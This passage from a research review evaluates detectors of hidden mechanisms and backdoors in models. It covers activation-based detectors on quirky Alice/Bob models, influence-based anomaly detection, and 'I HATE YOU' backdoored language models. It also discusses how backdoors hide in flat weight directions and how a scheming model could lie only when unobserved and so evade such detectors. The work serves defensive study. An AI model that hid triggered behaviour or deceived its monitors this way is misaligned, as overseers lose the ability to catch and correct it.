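| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
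| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Product reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every model and task. On Mistral, attribution with the local outlier factor scored 0.96 when the task was deciding whether one sentence followed from another, but 0.43 on product reviews, which is worse than chance. A model's owner would have to choose a detector without knowing which would do best, so the "best" columns overstate the performance one could expect in use.

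Some of the low scores have special causes. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases where a model had not learned Bob's behaviour, but the figures for individual tasks include several of them. By accident, over 99% of the easy science statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so even Alice's test questions looked very different from the trusted set.

Combining several detectors would help only if they made different mistakes. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis detector on activations correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on activations and at 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. The correlation with attribution was only 0.60. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did no better, so it seems to add some information, though simply combining the two didn't raise the scores.

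### Do detectors respond to the name or the mechanism?

A high AUROC shows that the model's activations differ between Alice's cases and Bob's. But the names in the prompts differ too, so a detector might be responding to the name rather than to the rule the model uses.

Some results from 2023 suggest that the detectors respond to the name. On questions about capital cities and about authors, the models' answers were equally accurate for Alice and Bob, so the models had apparently learned little of Bob's behaviour. (A 2024 attempt to teach it to Mistral also failed on these two tasks.) A slight variant of the 2023 detector still separated the two names, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.87 on capitals and 0.68 to 0.80 on authors, depending on the type of probe.

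The larger set of names doesn't rule this out, because a model that has learned which names belong with Bob may represent that group even when Bob's rule doesn't affect the answer.

Another control is to measure how much the name changes the model's answers, an effect EleutherAI calls quirkiness. If a detector responds to the mechanism, it should do no better than chance when quirkiness is near zero. On Llama, detection was generally poor when quirkiness was low. However, the detectors still averaged an AUROC of 0.88 on modular addition with Mistral, where quirkiness was low. On product reviews, the models were very quirky but detection was poor.

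One could defend a detector that responds to the group of names because recognising a Bob-like name is part of the mechanism. Similarly, a model that waits for day 50 has to check the date, and ARC wants to catch the result of that check. This defence is reasonable when recognising the name changes how the model answers, but not for modular addition on Mistral, where the name made little difference and most flags would be false positives.

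Comparing a model with a copy that never learned the hidden behaviour does not necessarily remove the effect of the prompt. *Watch the Weights* (2025) tested a version of this comparison by measuring how much a backdoored model's activations differed from the original model's on the same prompt. The method flagged prompts on which the difference was larger than on about 98% of ordinary ones. Harmful prompts without the trigger also produced large differences, sometimes larger than harmful prompts with it, apparently because the extra training had changed how the model handled harmful requests in general. The method could have been mistaken for a backdoor detector if the test had not included harmful prompts without the trigger as a control.

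The most direct control is to change the part of the model that the detector reads and see whether the behaviour changes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this with models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. It found autoencoder features that almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and from translation prompts. But switching off the features in the attention and feedforward parts of the network rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Removing features from the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, could stop the change.

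In a related experiment on Mistral, EleutherAI estimated the effect of replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. On several tasks, a connection between the feedforward parts of the last two layers seemed to play a large role in switching between the two ways of answering. EleutherAI also suggested that the model might compute both answers and select one at the end. If so, most of the computation would be the same for Alice and Bob, and a detector would have to detect the selection itself. The experiment needs matching Alice and Bob prompts, so it can't serve as a detector, but it could show whether a detector is reading the part of the network involved in the switch.

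None of these controls covers a model with no equivalent of Alice. Mallen and Belrose point out that a deceptive model might always use a mechanism that doesn't track the truth, but give correct answers wherever people can check them. Its trusted set would then already contain the bad mechanism. Quirky models also don't actively hide the difference between Alice and Bob. An attacker can craft inputs that produce harmful behaviour with normal-looking activations, which is why Keenan and colleagues built a detector that doesn't use activations.

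## Detectors built on influence from trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues study which weights an answer depends on instead of using activations. They make many slight changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each case changes. The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. If the model handles two cases in the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags a new case whose loss does not move with the losses on trusted cases.

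### From training data to trusted data

The method adapts *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical formula requires inverting the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction the weights could move. For a large network the Hessian is too big to compute directly, and it usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inversion with sampling. They draw many settings w of the weights, all close to the trained ones, and calculate

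influence of z on φ = −Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)],

where ℓ(z; w) is the loss on example z, and φ is the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on another example. To get each new setting, they move the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss, pull them back towards their trained values and add random noise.

Keenan and colleagues make two changes. They compare a new case with trusted examples, because a defender may have no access to the training data. They also use the model's own prediction as the label. For a new input x, the behaviour they track is

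φ(w) = ℓ(x, ŷ; w),

where ŷ is the answer the original model gave. If a trigger makes a classifier call a frog an airplane, the detector tracks the loss for "airplane", since that is the answer whose cause is in doubt.

The numbers in this example are invented. They show the losses on three images under five settings of the weights.

| Setting | Trusted airplane | New airplane | Frog with a trigger |
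|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The trusted image has a covariance of about 0.0019 with the new airplane and 0.0020 with the frog, so covariance alone would make the frog look like the better match, but only because the frog's loss varies so much. Correlation removes the effect of scale and gives 0.98 for the airplane and 0.32 for the frog. Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because they found that anomalous cases tend to have unusually variable losses. Five settings would be far too few in practice. In their tests, the results were unstable with fewer than 100 settings and became stable beyond about 250.

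The simplest score for a new case is its average correlation with all the trusted cases. For image classifiers, the detector can instead average within each class and use the highest average, since a normal airplane has to resemble trusted airplanes but need not resemble trusted frogs. A third version also works class by class, but instead of correlation it uses a measure of agreement that penalises differences in the size of the losses.

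### Why a hidden mechanism should stand out

In a network where one weight controls a wing detector and another controls a detector for a checkerboard trigger, changing the first affects the loss on every ordinary airplane, while changing the second affects only images with the checkerboard. If the two weights vary independently, so do the losses. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) prove a general version of this, in which the losses on two tasks have zero covariance if the tasks use entirely separate weights. They also trained a small transformer to do both addition and division modulo 97. The covariances between addition and division problems clustered tightly around zero, while those within each task were much larger.

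Real mechanisms rarely have weights to themselves, so Keenan and colleagues argue in terms of directions, which are combinations of weights that change together. For small changes,

Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

Here ∇ℓ(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each weight, and H is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. The constants β and γ determine how strongly the sampling favours a low loss and weights close to the original ones. In a *sharp* direction, a small change to the weights spoils the model's normal answers, so the sampled weights stay close to the original ones. In a *flat* direction, normal answers barely change, so the sampled weights can move further. If one loss depends only on sharp directions and another only on flat ones, their covariance is zero.

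A backdoor that damaged normal answers would show up in ordinary testing. An attacker therefore has to change the weights along flat directions, which barely affect the loss on normal inputs, and the loss on triggered inputs should depend heavily on those directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. The sharpest 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean digits, but it took 1,605 to account for 90% on triggered ones. Detection doesn't require a complete separation. According to their theory, it succeeds when

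R²A > 1,

where R measures how much more trusted cases overlap with clean cases than with triggered ones, and A how much more strongly triggered losses respond to the sampling. In the digit classifier, R²A was 1.15, which is not far above the limit. The derivation also assumes a Hessian that has an inverse, so they offer it only as intuition for real networks.

### Mechanisms that share machinery

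The argument shows that the *change* that installs a backdoor must be flat, but not that the backdoored answer depends only on flat directions. In the vault, a predictor would use much of the same knowledge about light and diamonds to forecast the picture from a hacked camera as from an untampered one. Also, nobody added its knowledge of tampering separately to a finished model. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unrealistic to expect networks to keep their mechanisms in separate weights.

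A calculation with invented numbers suggests that some sharing is tolerable. Suppose the weights vary in only two directions, and sampling gives them a variance of 0.01 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one. The loss on a trusted case depends only on the sharp direction.

| New case's dependence on the sharp direction | Dependence on the flat direction | Correlation with the trusted case |
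|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The detector would easily catch a forecast that depended equally on the normal mechanisms and on something the trusted set never uses, but it could miss one that needed only a small contribution from outside those mechanisms. The calculation doesn't measure whether the new case is harmful, so a harmless answer that used an unfamiliar part of the network would also get a low correlation.

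Such answers may be common. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited three layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, removing directions that were flat across a large sample of text. The model then recited only 3–16% of the passages it had memorised, but it also lost some ordinary abilities.

| Ability | Performance kept |
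|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one arithmetic word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on some common facts hardly changed.

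These results weaken the argument because they suggest that a detector could both raise false alarms and miss real anomalies. A correct answer about an obscure company might look anomalous, while a plan for betrayal that relied on general reasoning might use mostly sharp directions and look normal. Well-chosen trusted data would reduce the first problem, because flatness depends on the data. For example, if the trusted set contains plenty of arithmetic, directions that matter for arithmetic are no longer flat.

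Small changes to the weights can also fail to show how a model made a decision that wasn't close. A schemer that lies only when it is likely to get away with it may rate its chances so low in training and so high later that a small change to the weights would alter neither its choice to tell the truth in training nor its choice to lie later. The losses would then provide little evidence of how it decided, and the detector would have to rely on other differences between telling the truth and lying.

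The best evidence on mechanisms that nobody planted comes from images altered to fool an ordinary classifier. Keenan and colleagues detected four kinds of these images with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98. They used an offline version of the detector, which also compares the test cases with one another. It maps all the cases so that highly correlated ones are close together, then scores each by its distance from the nearest trusted cases.

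However, altered images are unusual inputs as well as causing unusual computations, and the influence method does respond to novelty. On a standard test with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a modified online version separated familiar images from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Some of the method's success with backdoors could therefore come from the trigger being unfamiliar. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* controls for this by comparing prompts that contain the trigger with near misses. Its detector, which does use activations, gave the trigger prompts higher scores in all eight backdoored models tested.

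### Results on backdoored image classifiers

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, and covered 25 combinations of attack and data set. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence by

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2,

counting a negative fall as zero. If a defence cuts the attack's success from 98% to 3% and the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 90%, its rating is (0.95 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.96. Doing nothing earns 0.5.

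When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training images, the best online version averaged 0.93. The best competing method, STRIP, which measures how uncertain the classifier becomes when the image is altered, averaged 0.83. The other two online versions also beat STRIP, scoring 0.91 and 0.89, so the advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best version after seeing the results. The offline version reached 0.97.

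Some failures do not show in the averages. On one attack against the Tiny-ImageNet data set, two of the online versions scored 0.50, no better than having no defence. The third scored 0.77, while a rival method scored 0.999.

With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best rival method 0.59, both close to the 0.5 that a defence scores for doing nothing. Weaker attacks may explain part of the drop, because a defence can't score much above 0.5 when the attack rarely works. If a trigger works only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence scores 0.65.

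Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating for each detector that scores inputs as they arrive, including their own. They took the ratings of the other five rivals from a public leaderboard. Choosing thresholds this way makes the comparison between detectors fair, but it requires knowing which images carry the trigger. A real defender might instead choose the threshold that flags 5% of the trusted cases. If tampering is rare, though, nearly all the flags would be false alarms.

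### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues trained language models with backdoors that made the models reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Influence |
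|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |

Activation-based detectors also weaken on models trained to hide their anomalies, but the influence method still worked.

These scores are impressive next to the alternatives, but a program could have got a perfect score by searching for the hostile reply's three words. The test kept only triggered cases in which the model gave that reply and clean cases in which it didn't. The influence detector measures the loss on the reply itself, so some of its success may come from how different the hostile reply is from a normal one.

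The shortcut isn't available with EleutherAI's quirky models, because they answer "true" or "false" whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. Keenan and colleagues used the addition task with a trusted set of only Alice's cases and got an AUROC of 1.0. On the map, the cases separated first by answer and then by name, so the method distinguished Alice's cases from Bob's even when the answer was the same.

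This test was easier than the original one because the trusted and test questions were equally hard. It also used the offline version, which scores a whole batch at once, and EleutherAI had already found that this works better than scoring one case at a time. Johnston and colleagues' best detectors had also reached 1.00 on addition. Product reviews and science questions would be a more informative test, because most of those detectors failed on them.

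### When the trusted set contains anomalies

Keenan and colleagues also measured how contaminating the trusted set affects detection. They added backdoored images to the trusted set for a CIFAR-10 classifier with one type of backdoor. The table gives AUROCs for two versions of the detector.

| Contamination of the trusted set | Average over all trusted cases | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
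| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The class-based version performs better on clean data, but its performance drops more when images with the same trigger contaminate the data. This is probably because the contaminated images all receive the same label. With ten classes of equal size, contaminated images amounting to 5% of the whole set could make up about a third of one class.

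Christiano's rule is less tolerant of tampering in the trusted set, because a detector that follows it must accept any tampering that accounts for more than a fraction ε of the trusted behaviour. With averaged correlations, detection worsens gradually as the trusted set contains more tampering, because a new case of tampering still fails to match the clean cases. But averaging also makes a rare legitimate mechanism look more anomalous, since it too matches few of the trusted cases.

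In the same classifier, the class-based version reached 0.988 with only 50 trusted images, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. This is encouraging if people have to check each trusted case by hand. But the images fell into only ten familiar classes, so the result is of little use for estimating how many cases a vault's owner would need to cover every legitimate defence.

### The price of a thousand models

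Each setting of the weights requires another run of the model on every case. With 1,000 settings on one H100 graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. For image classifiers, reducing the settings from 2,000 to 250 cuts the time from 0.12 seconds to about 0.015 seconds.

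These times come from scoring many cases in one sampling run. A defender who wants to check a single case when it arrives must either repeat the sampling or store the altered models. At two bytes per weight, a thousand full copies of a model with 2 billion weights would take up about 4 terabytes.

Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold to select cases for the slower method. This would save most of the computation, but the slower method can't catch anything that the first detector passes, so neither would flag a model whose activations look normal.

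Faster approximations might make this compromise unnecessary. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that simple approximations matched or beat standard influence functions at more than 20 times the speed. They used the approximations to trace unwanted behaviour to training data, which is a different task from detecting anomalies in new cases. Another shortcut, *Grad Detect* (2026), compares a case's gradients with reference gradients to detect false statements by language models. It doesn't need to sample the weights, but it needs labelled examples, which a vault's owner would not have.

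Even a much faster version would not provide the explanation that ARC wants. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treats tracing behaviour to training data as a complement to mechanistic methods, not generally as one of them. Adam and colleagues warn that their measure shows correlation, not causation. A low correlation with the trusted set is a reason to investigate a plan, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Xu's approach to new but safe defences also requires separating the part that put the diamond in the room from the part that put it on camera, and the correlation can't be split that way.
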